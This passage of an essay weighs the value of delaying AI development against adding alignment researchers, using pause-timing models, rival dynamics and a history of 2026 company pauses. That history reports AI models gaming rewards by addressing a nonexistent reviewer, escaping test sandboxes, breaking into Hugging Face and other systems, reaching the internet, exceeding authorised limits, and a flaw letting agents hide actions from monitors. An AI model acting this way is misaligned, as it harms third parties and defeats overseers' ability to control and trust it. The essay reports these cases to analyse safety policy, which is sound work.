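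The choice between them depends on how many developers one person can slow down. Cancelling 0.3% of the work of 30,000 developers means cancelling the work of about 100 people. Someone persuading developers to quit one at a time would need to persuade that many, or more if companies hire replacements, whereas designing a single test that makes all the leading companies wait for a week would be enough. Emrik said that a larger industry also contains more people whom a good argument or regulation can reach. Max Clarke, another reader, suggested that only about 30 people were really advancing alignment and 3,000 were advancing AI. The remaining 270 safety researchers would then each have about 11 important developers to influence, though he stressed that this was a big "if".

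We can also use the rule to check the estimate in the footnote. If we ignore the adjustment for quality, a return of 1.5 to 5 hours for each hour means that one person working for five years in a field of 300 delays AI by about 9 to 30 days. A hundred equally successful people would delay it by two and a half to eight years. That seems very optimistic, so either much of the return comes from counting late hours as more valuable, or the first few people would use up the best opportunities.

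Attempts to delay AI can also backfire. Habryka, commenting on the essay by Larsen and colleagues, argued that many such attempts shorten the time available, because people who hear how powerful AI will be often want to help build it. Clarke worried that clumsy outreach would make mainstream researchers unwilling to cooperate later. If someone has a 60% chance of delaying AI by five days and a 40% chance of bringing it five days closer, the average delay is one day, less than even the 1.8 days needed with 1,000 researchers. Emrik himself later became much less optimistic about buying time, though he still thought it deserved serious study.

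### Time that extra people cannot replace

Under the break-even rule, a year of work by 1,000 people equals 1,000 years of work by one person. But some steps have to follow others. A researcher can't interpret an experiment before running it, and may not know which experiment to run next until the first is finished. Serial research time is the calendar time these steps take, however many people are available. Larsen and colleagues noted that some people consider it the main bottleneck in alignment.

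A common way to represent this is

output = (people)^λ × years

where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well people can work in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the number of people is as good as doubling the time. At λ = 0.5, doubling the people multiplies output by only 1.41, while doubling the years still multiplies it by 2, and a field would need four times as many people to match twice as many years.

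Estimates of λ are mostly informed guesses. In a discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R and D*, about how far automation could speed up AI research, one participant treated 0.4 as a strong penalty for working in parallel. At that value, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to having the original number work only about five times as fast. Another argued that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that more groups would be harder to manage. Both were discussing AI research in general, and alignment could well be harder to divide up because researchers disagree about what the problems are.

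Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to work in parallel as something technology can improve. In its example, engineers who want to make a robot factory more productive have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and extra staff can't eliminate the waiting. An accurate simulator would let them test many changes at once. Better tools could therefore raise λ in alignment too, and make calendar time less scarce.

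A low λ makes delay look better in Emrik's rule. At λ = 0.5, adding one person to a field of 1,000 raises output by only 0.05%, so with five years left the break-even delay falls from 1.8 days to 0.9. But if AI developers' work is equally hard to divide, losing one developer also slows progress by half as much, and Linch's factor returns to 100. Serial research time therefore strengthens the case for persuading individual developers to leave only if alignment work is harder to divide than the work of making AI more capable. It gives more support to measures that make everyone wait at once.

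The value of extra time may also depend on reaching a threshold, which the smooth formula doesn't show. If an alignment method requires four consecutive two-year steps and dangerous AI is five years away, hiring more people won't finish it in time. A one-year delay would also be too short, but a three-year delay would be enough. Many small delays by different people could then be worth a great deal together, even if each looks useless alone. But if several research programmes could each succeed quickly, extra people can start more of them, and the best-shot reasoning about independent attempts applies.

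### Pausing early or late

In 2026, formal models began to compare the timing of slowdowns in more detail. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He took most of the important assumptions from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In his model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

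Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it hasn't already. Part of the hazard comes from operating the current model and part from advancing to a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. If hazards over the whole period add up to H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. In the simplest version, a pause lowers H by approximately

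(m × A) − w

for each month it lasts. Here m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model running while everyone waits. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause is worth about 0.117. It would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

The value of a pause falls as development goes on, and turns negative shortly before month 16. By then the current AI system is already dangerous to operate, and there is less hazard left for new knowledge to reduce. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and a pause at any point increases the danger. A pause is also worth less if AI is less dangerous to begin with. If full-speed development carried only a 10% risk and everything else in the model stayed the same, the first month would reduce that risk by about 0.8 percentage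 points instead of 3.

Gan then considered the main reasons to wait. Stronger models might make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained from weak models might not apply to strong ones. He compared 12-month pauses in which the company moves its computing power from capability research to safety research, then resumes development at its old pace.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
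|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses much of its value. Even then, it lowers the risk by just three percentage points, which is small compared with the gain from pausing at all.

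These figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not on measurements. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a simpler 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, the AI Futures Project's guess for a different policy. The main model also leaves out any danger after the 18 months. If danger continued, a late pause would have more of it left to reduce.

The model doesn't necessarily contradict Larsen and colleagues, who preferred extra time near the end. Even its earliest pause begins when AI can already automate software engineering, which was far in the future when they wrote. We therefore can't use the model to judge whether a slowdown in 2022 would have been better. It suggests that once AI is that capable, waiting until the last few months is risky.

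The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, came closer to the 2022 argument. He expects safety research to progress moderately until a system ready to become artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and then very rapidly for weeks or months, because researchers can study that system directly. Fast progress might continue for about a year before the easier problems run out. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, it is even best to speed up the earlier stage.

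Part of the difference comes from when each model assumes AI is dangerous. Bostrom assumes most of the risk comes at deployment, so researchers can study an undeployed system at little risk. In Gan's model, a powerful system is dangerous even while researchers are studying it. Bostrom's plan therefore looks better if a company can reliably contain the system, and worse if the system might escape or the company might start using it anyway.

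An early slowdown might also use up people's willingness to wait. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, raises the possibility that anyone with a limited "slowing budget" should save it until safety research is most productive. Bostrom adds that people who have sat through an apparently pointless pause may refuse a later one. Grace leaves the question open, but she also points out that public opinion can change fast, so one year of delay might bring the support needed for more. A late pause relies on companies and governments being ready to stop when the rewards for continuing are greatest. They would need tests and agreements by then, and somebody has to prepare those early.

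Research done early also has more time to spread. Emrik gave the example of a useful but difficult idea that only a few people learn at first. As more researchers adopt it, others notice and follow, so an idea found several years before the deadline may help far more people than the same idea found in the final year. This is a reason to do research now, even for someone who wants a delay later.

### Is a year or two worth having?

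In her essay, Grace replies to reasons people had given her for not trying to slow AI down. One was that the effort is futile because everyone will die a few years later anyway. She answered that an extra year gives eight billion people more time to improve the situation, and only a tiny fraction of them need to use it well. Relations between countries may also improve in that time. A count of alignment researchers leaves out these benefits.

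She also doubted that a year or two was the limit. Societies have often held back valuable technologies for much longer. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries also restrict human cloning and genetic modification without a central agreement. These examples undermine the claim that nobody can stop a profitable technology. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a country that gives up cloning doesn't expect to give its enemies a military advantage.

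Another objection was that regulators don't understand AI well enough to regulate it properly. Grace thought this mattered little if the aim is just to slow AI down, since badly informed rules slow things down all the time. But clumsy rules could also slow safety research, and a well-timed pause before deployment would require officials to know quite precisely what to stop.

### Rivals

If a careful developer slows down, a less careful one may overtake it. Thomas Larsen considered this the strongest argument against buying time. In 2022, he and his co-authors thought that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few similar developers were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors, though they weren't sure the lead was real. They were willing to accept some risk of losing it because they thought most of the danger came from having no alignment method. They also preferred measures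 that would slow every company, such as audits that new developers would feel pressure to accept.

Grace questioned whether developers are in an arms race. In her simplest model, building AI costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each player is then better off building, whatever the other does. She then supposed that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose all ten of their units. Building alone now has an average payoff of −1, compared with 0 if nobody builds. But if the other player is already building, joining in gives −6 and holding back gives −10. Each player's best choice is therefore to do whatever the other does.

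With Grace's payoffs, the game remains an arms race in which both players should build if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%. Between 45% and 90%, each player should match the other, and above 90% neither should build. She stresses that the numbers are invented, and the thresholds depend entirely on them. Players also act on their own estimates of the risk, so a developer who puts it at 5% will see an ordinary arms race, whatever the real risk is. Persuading that developer may do more to prevent a race than any improvement in one's own position.

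A developer that slows down to work on safety may also make its rivals safer. In another of Grace's examples, a rival puts everything into capabilities but gets half the benefit of your safety work. Putting everything into safety leaves you no chance of building AGI first, but it is still the best choice in that example because it makes the rival's system much less dangerous. With other plausible numbers, speeding up would be better.

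Gan assumed that a delay could last only until the rival country caught up. The AI Futures Project estimated that the leading country was four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. Gan therefore set a deadline of 30 months, with 18 for development and 12 for delay. He also capped the hazard from each of three companies at about 1.6% a month. To stay under that cap, safety research would have to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which would take at least 17 months even with all the available computing power. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as he assumed, no plan could meet both the cap and the deadline. A year's delay might then leave a large risk, and a longer delay would let the rival catch up.

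### Computing power that builds up during a pause

Companies might keep buying computer chips during a pause, and researchers might keep finding more efficient methods. AI could then advance in a sudden jump when the pause ended, which people in the field call an overhang. Bostrom points out that society would then have had less experience living with weaker systems. Grace mentions a related argument that faster progress now could use up the available computing power and leave less room for a jump later.

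Gan's equations give an idea of the size of the problem. He assumes that a company's computing power quadruples in a year and that half of it goes to capability research. If the company paused this research for a year at the start and then resumed it with the same share, the research would have four times as much computing power as before the pause and would go twice as fast. The 18 months of development would take only about 11, so the 12-month pause would delay the final system by about five months.

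The same growth could make development safer if the company kept to its original pace. It would then need only an eighth of its computing power for capability research, and could put much of the rest into safety. The danger from an overhang therefore depends on whether anyone limits the speed of development after the pause. Without such a limit, a pause may gain much less time than it lasts.

### Postponed benefits

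A delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. Bostrom considers the effect on people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent AI might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including those of old age. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately would then give people a higher life expectancy than never building it, even if the chance of it killing everyone were as high as 97%.

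The result changes once people can wait for a safer launch. Bostrom finds that delay is usually worthwhile when the initial risk is high and safety research makes steady progress, though the best delay is often only a few years. Very slow progress favours an earlier launch because waiting achieves little, while very fast progress soon makes the launch safe enough. Old and sick people have the most to lose from waiting.

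About 170,000 people die each day. If AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay means about 62 million more deaths, or about 0.8% of a population of eight billion. Counting only those eight billion people, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A pause that achieved anything like the reductions in Gan's model would easily exceed that threshold. A tenth year of delay might not, if safety research had slowed down by then.

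Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* met strong criticism. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström read it as an argument for rushing towards superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. One critic in the online discussion said that the calculation assumed away nearly every moral and practical problem and had close to no relevance for policy. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a more complicated question, and that he would not endorse the standpoint of existing people as the correct one all things considered. The paper leaves out future generations. As Bostrom notes, his 2003 work showed that if their interests count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

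## Attempts to buy time, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, people who wanted to delay AI development by a year had little more than proposals. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each held back parts of their work for weeks at a time and published their reasons. These delays support the time-and-talent view if campaigns for delay caused them, but if safety tests, incident reports and security rules did, some of the time came from supporting work.

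### Routes proposed in 2022

Larsen and colleagues followed their case for buying time with *Ways to buy time*, a list of methods. It assumed that when AGI arrives depends largely on the culture of the leading AI companies, meaning how worried their leaders and researchers are and whether they can act on that worry without great sacrifice. The essay favoured conversations with company researchers, demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and events where company researchers could meet alignment researchers. It also suggested looking for flaws in the alignment methods that companies rely on, supporting the companies' own safety teams, and promoting safety standards.

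By the essay's estimate, one or two very capable teams could run all the events needed, while five or more could usefully work on demonstrations.

The essay again predicted that safety tests would make companies postpone dangerous releases, and cited a project led by Beth Barnes that was developing such tests. That project later became METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Companies and journalists now often cite METR.

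The essay also warned that clumsy outreach could backfire, and that meetings could give developers ideas for more powerful systems. One commenter on the essay was more pessimistic. They thought that about half the proposals do harm when people carry them out badly, and that additional people would probably carry them out badly. They considered the other half excellent, but said that safety and governance teams inside the companies were already doing that work and were much better placed to do it. They therefore thought the way to help was to join one of those teams.

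The best-known public campaign came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer paused.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023. He wrote that nobody could say then what to do with the extra months, and that the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive people much, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is close to the argument that extra time is more useful when researchers have advanced systems to study. The conclusion also suits Amodei's interests, since the letter had asked his company to pause.

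### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed most of the following slowdowns themselves.

| When | What the company held back | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic: a training run for its model Mythos Preview | Three days of training discarded | The model had learned to game its rewards |
| April | Anthropic: changes to its training environments | About a month | Faulty environments were outpacing the checks |
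| July–August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident and early test results for Astra |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| August | Anthropic: outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training | Its models had entered real computer systems without permission |
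| September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model had reached the internet |
| October | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with GPT-6.2 out by early December | Internal tests |
| November | Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |

During a test in July, OpenAI's models escaped their closed environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended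 for release.

A test result added to the delay. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a set of voluntary rules that link dangerous abilities to required safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, so it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By September it had concluded that Astra did reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at the Critical level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

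OpenAI used the time mainly for security. It isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. The company also changed its training to discourage unsafe behaviour. In OpenAI's simulation of the July test, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. We can't tell how much of that improvement came from the pause, because OpenAI also credits alignment work that had been going on for much longer.

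OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But the restrictions seem to have delayed some safety research too. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, while a significant number of other tasks stayed paused. So a security pause doesn't automatically give alignment researchers more time with advanced models, and may briefly give them less.

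OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error on 20 September to gain limited internet access. During the pause, it built training environments that work offline and had its strongest models try to break out of them. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, these models escaped hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after a pause of 11 days according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

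In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

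At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. In early December, Mowshowitz's weekly review *AI #197* described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, so customers waited at most about two months for a successor.

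Withholding a release may buy less time than pausing training. It keeps a model away from people who might misuse it, but the developer can still use the model to help build the next one. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. That is a real commercial sacrifice, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's research slowed down.

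Anthropic's other delays began before the summer's incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company's staff noticed a model in training writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. The model had learned to please whoever was scoring it, so the company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. By spring, engineers were producing training environments faster than anyone could check them. Anthropic froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features.

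On 30 July, Anthropic reported incidents in which its models had gained access to real computer systems during evaluations. After these incidents, the company stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Meanwhile, it built software that detects and blocks a model's attempts to escape a test.

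To test whether faulty environments could explain such behaviour, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's released models did nothing as severe. This is some evidence that the April freeze was useful, though it comes from the company's own experiment.

### What caused the pauses

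Up to October, nearly all the delay followed from tests, monitoring or incidents. Anthropic searched its records in July because OpenAI had reported an incident, and found the three cases it then made public. Neither company needed to accept the whole argument about AI takeover before it acted, because a model had already broken into somebody's computers or a test had shown that it could.

The 2022 commenter was largely right about who would be able to act. The companies made the decisions, and their own staff found many of the problems. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found one of them. It reported on 4 August that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing.

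Larsen and colleagues can also claim some credit, because their list included safety standards and evidence of dangerous behaviour, although in 2026 much of the evidence came from accidents. The pauses therefore fit their version of buying time well. They fit the time-and-talent view less well, because it treats delay and supporting work as alternatives, and here the delay came from the supporting work of testers and security staff.

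Another possible explanation gives more weight to persuasion. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. If so, worried staff had some power over their employer, and the people who had persuaded them to worry contributed to the delay. That would support the 2022 essay's assumption that company culture affects the pace of AI. But this is one observer's judgement, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the threat of departures mattered.

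### Pledges and public campaigns

Anthropic made most of these delays after weakening its formal promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had required it to guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, but the February 2026 version dropped that requirement. According to Security Careers Help's *Anthropic abandons core AI safety promise*, which summarises a report in TIME, Anthropic now commits to delaying development only if it considers itself the leader in AI and believes that the risk of catastrophe is significant. A company following this rule would not have to delay development while it believed it was behind a competitor.

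The old guarantee can't have caused the freeze in April or the halts in August, because Anthropic had already abandoned it. Voluntary rules can still be useful. OpenAI's framework was also voluntary, but it specified an ability to test for and the safeguards that a model with that ability would need, so staff could act on a test result without first debating again whether the company should ever slow down.

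In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 people eventually signed. They feared that AI which automates AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control it, and said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace, so that society would have "the option to buy time", but they did not ask anyone to pause.

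The letter alone therefore doesn't explain the summer's pauses. Anthropic's August post distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety ahead of speed from coordination across the industry. It places Anthropic's halts in the first group and the letter in the second. The letter may have made it easier for managers to admit that they were slowing down. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz observed that a discussion that began with the letter became much more alarmed as details of the Hugging Face incident emerged.

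Amodei said he published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September because of the same incident and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He thought slowing down might provide an "extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability, and that alignment work in that time could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek a worldwide agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

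*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The 2023 letter had achieved nothing comparable. The incidents probably explain much of the difference, because they gave the companies a problem of their own to solve, though the earlier campaign may have made the idea of a pause familiar.

Agreement in principle was still far from securing an extra year. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and need government support. The Associated Press reported at the end of September that President Trump refused to slow the industry down (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). In December his officials met companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord. The dates they announced, as listed in CNA's *US administration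 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), were for internal controls, outside auditors and reviews by company boards, and none limited the pace of development. The administration was thus willing to promote some supporting work but rejected delay as a goal.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The strongest candidate for a delay not prompted by an incident came in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model from November to January at the pretraining stage, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment.

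Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The company had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun to train sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

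The effects of campaigning and security are hard to separate here. Amodei had argued publicly for a slower pace two months earlier, and presumably his own argument influenced him. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches points out that the prospectus attributed the delay to protecting model weights from theft. A security requirement therefore explains at least part of the delay, even if Amodei's wider views made him more willing to accept it.

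Postponing training by six weeks may also delay dangerous AI very little. The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported a median delay of only two or three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated it. The delay is probably so short because research continues in the meantime, so the company can later make up much of the lost time.

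Even two or three days would be a respectable result for one person's effort. Under the break-even rule for buying time, that much delay gives a field of 1,000 alignment researchers about five to eight extra person-years of work. But this holds only if the effort delays the first dangerous system anyone builds.

Anthropic's other experiment looks more effective in the same model. After training a system that advances the frontier, the company now waits 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable, though it may use the system for safety research immediately. This wait recurs with every new frontier model, whereas postponing one training run causes only one interruption. The wait therefore matters more as AI does more of the work of building its successors.

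| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, and he stresses that the longer wait's effects are very uncertain. Amodei has asked Congress to require the longer wait. Lifland's figures for it assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even under those assumptions, the delay would be less than half the shortest period Amodei had hoped for in September.

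People outside Anthropic cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches notes that the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that it decides when its own security is good enough. The same essay accepts that something was probably postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, since Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Independent evaluators inside the company could check both, and such auditing could make a promised delay believable.

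Rivals' progress is a larger uncertainty. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source that mostly collects criticism of Amodei's essay. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. Customers thus kept receiving stronger systems, but the launches are weak evidence of how fast research was moving, because companies train models months before release. None of the accounts of the pauses covers what competitors were training at the time. If a competitor went ahead at full speed and builds the first dangerous system, a pause at OpenAI or Anthropic will have changed who builds that system but not delayed it.

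### Plan A

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay than either company has attempted. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. He thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so it could not wait that long by itself.

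His group therefore recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious. American officials would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Plan A is the group's version of such a deal. If negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would turn to Plan B, which is to resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind and look for ways to slow China down. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

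They also disagree about how to slow down. Amodei would let the government block models whose safety and security have not kept up with their abilities, which resembles how OpenAI handled Astra. Lifland also supports letting the government block such models, but he would rather limit the computing power companies can use for AI research. He expects disputes over decisions about particular models because the science of assessing their risks is still poor. A limit on computing power would avoid many of these disputes, though inspectors would still have to check that companies obeyed it. Either approach would need a lot of supporting work.

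Some readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten objected that Plan A relied on unrealistically good decisions by the American government. Others asked who would control the permitted rate of progress and what would stop them from abusing that power. Another reader asked how the plan would change if AI's ability to improve itself stalled, since a slowdown would then postpone useful inventions for little gain.

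The scenario begins after several alarming advances have convinced the US government that events are getting out of control. One sceptical reader did not expect this, but promised to support some kind of international agreement if AI caused economic growth above 10% a year, unemployment above 20%, or security threats far worse than those seen so far. The first two conditions would probably be met only after AI had transformed the economy, which would be very late to start an agreement that needs years to work. In practice, the sceptic's support may therefore depend on whether somebody detects and documents a serious security threat before then.

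## How unequal researchers' contributions are

The time-and-talent view also calls for recruiting exceptional researchers to use the extra time. If Larsen and colleagues were right that the best researchers are plausibly more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median, one more exceptional researcher could be worth dozens of ordinary ones.

### The 2022 graph

They illustrated the idea with a graph of impact by percentile, with one curve for technical alignment research and one for buying time. They believed that research has the heavier tail, meaning that a few people at the top account for more of the total impact. The curves are based on this belief rather than on measurements, and are described in the caption as a rough approximation. According to the caption, both curves should also dip below zero, because either kind of work can do harm.

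They started by considering the median participant in SERI-MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. They thought many such people could write a paper demonstrating a theoretical worry in a real AI system, explain clearly why alignment is hard, or organise a good meeting. They didn't expect them to invent a research agenda or make a major conceptual advance. Much of the work they thought the median participant could do is supporting work.

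But social influence may be as heavy-tailed as research, because people listen to whoever others already listen to. One trusted adviser may change a company's policy when a hundred well-informed strangers get no reply. If so, an average researcher who switched to persuasion would probably have little effect there too. Larsen and colleagues considered this a reasonable objection, though they still expected research to be more unequal. They also allowed that designing a good safety test might be more heavy-tailed than running interpretability experiments, so how unequal contributions are may depend more on the project than on the category of work.

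### What a heavy tail looks like

Suppose the median researcher in a field produces one unit of useful work a year. Under a normal distribution (a bell curve), most people produce close to the median and nobody produces ten times as much. Under a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of output follows a bell curve with a spread of σ (sigma), which stretches the upper end. Under a Pareto distribution, the share of people who produce more than x falls in proportion to x^(−α), and a smaller α (alpha) gives a heavier tail. When α is about 1.16, 20% of people produce 80% of the total.

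The mean of a lognormal distribution is e^(σ²/2) times its median. In a Pareto distribution, the top fraction q of people produce a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the total. The figures below come from these and similar formulas.

| Distribution | Share produced by the top 1% | Mean ÷ median | 99th percentile ÷ median | Average of the top 1% ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.3 | 1.8% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
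| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9% | 1.6 | 10 | 15 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 20% | 3.1 | 33 | 63 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 10% | 1.4 | 7 | 14 |
| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 53% | 4.0 | 29 | 211 |

The lognormal distribution with σ = 1.5 roughly matches the 2022 essay's 50-to-100-times claim, since its top 1% of researchers are on average 63 times as productive as the median. Yet they produce only a fifth of the total. The rest comes from the other 99%, many of whom are five or ten times as productive as the median. Someone can therefore accept the essay's claim and still reject the conclusion that only exceptional researchers matter.

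The same distribution strengthens the case for delay. Because the mean is 3.1 times the median, a field of 300 people does as much work in an extra year as about 920 median researchers would. For a median researcher with five years left, the break-even delay falls from about six days to two.

### Output in other fields

In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) tested whether individual performance follows a bell curve, using 198 samples with 633,263 people. Of these, 490,185 were researchers in 54 academic fields. For each field, O'Boyle and Aguinis counted the articles each researcher had published between January 2000 and June 2009 in the five journals with the highest impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles.

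The top 1% of authors produced 10% of the output, and the top 5% produced 26%. If output in agriculture followed a bell curve, about 35 of the 25,006 authors would have had ten or more articles, but 460 did.

In their data, the mean was 1.9 articles and almost two-thirds of authors were below it, so the median author had published one. Authors in the top 1% averaged about 19, and an author at the 99.86th percentile, roughly the top one in 700, had published 26. These are about 19 and 26 times the median, large differences, but less than 50 to 100 times.

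Counting a routine article as much as a revolutionary one probably understates the inequality in the value of researchers' work. But giving every co-author full credit could overstate it, because the head of a large laboratory may get credit whenever a member publishes. The study also excludes anyone who published nothing in the chosen journals. Including them might have lowered the median to zero, making it impossible to express output as a multiple of the median.

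The Pareto curve fitted better than the bell curve in all 54 fields, and in 186 of the 198 samples. However, O'Boyle and Aguinis compared only those two shapes. The counts started at one and most people were at or near one, so a bell curve could hardly have fitted well. A lognormal distribution might have fitted as well as the Pareto. Their result is good evidence of a heavy tail, but it doesn't show how much the very best researchers contribute.

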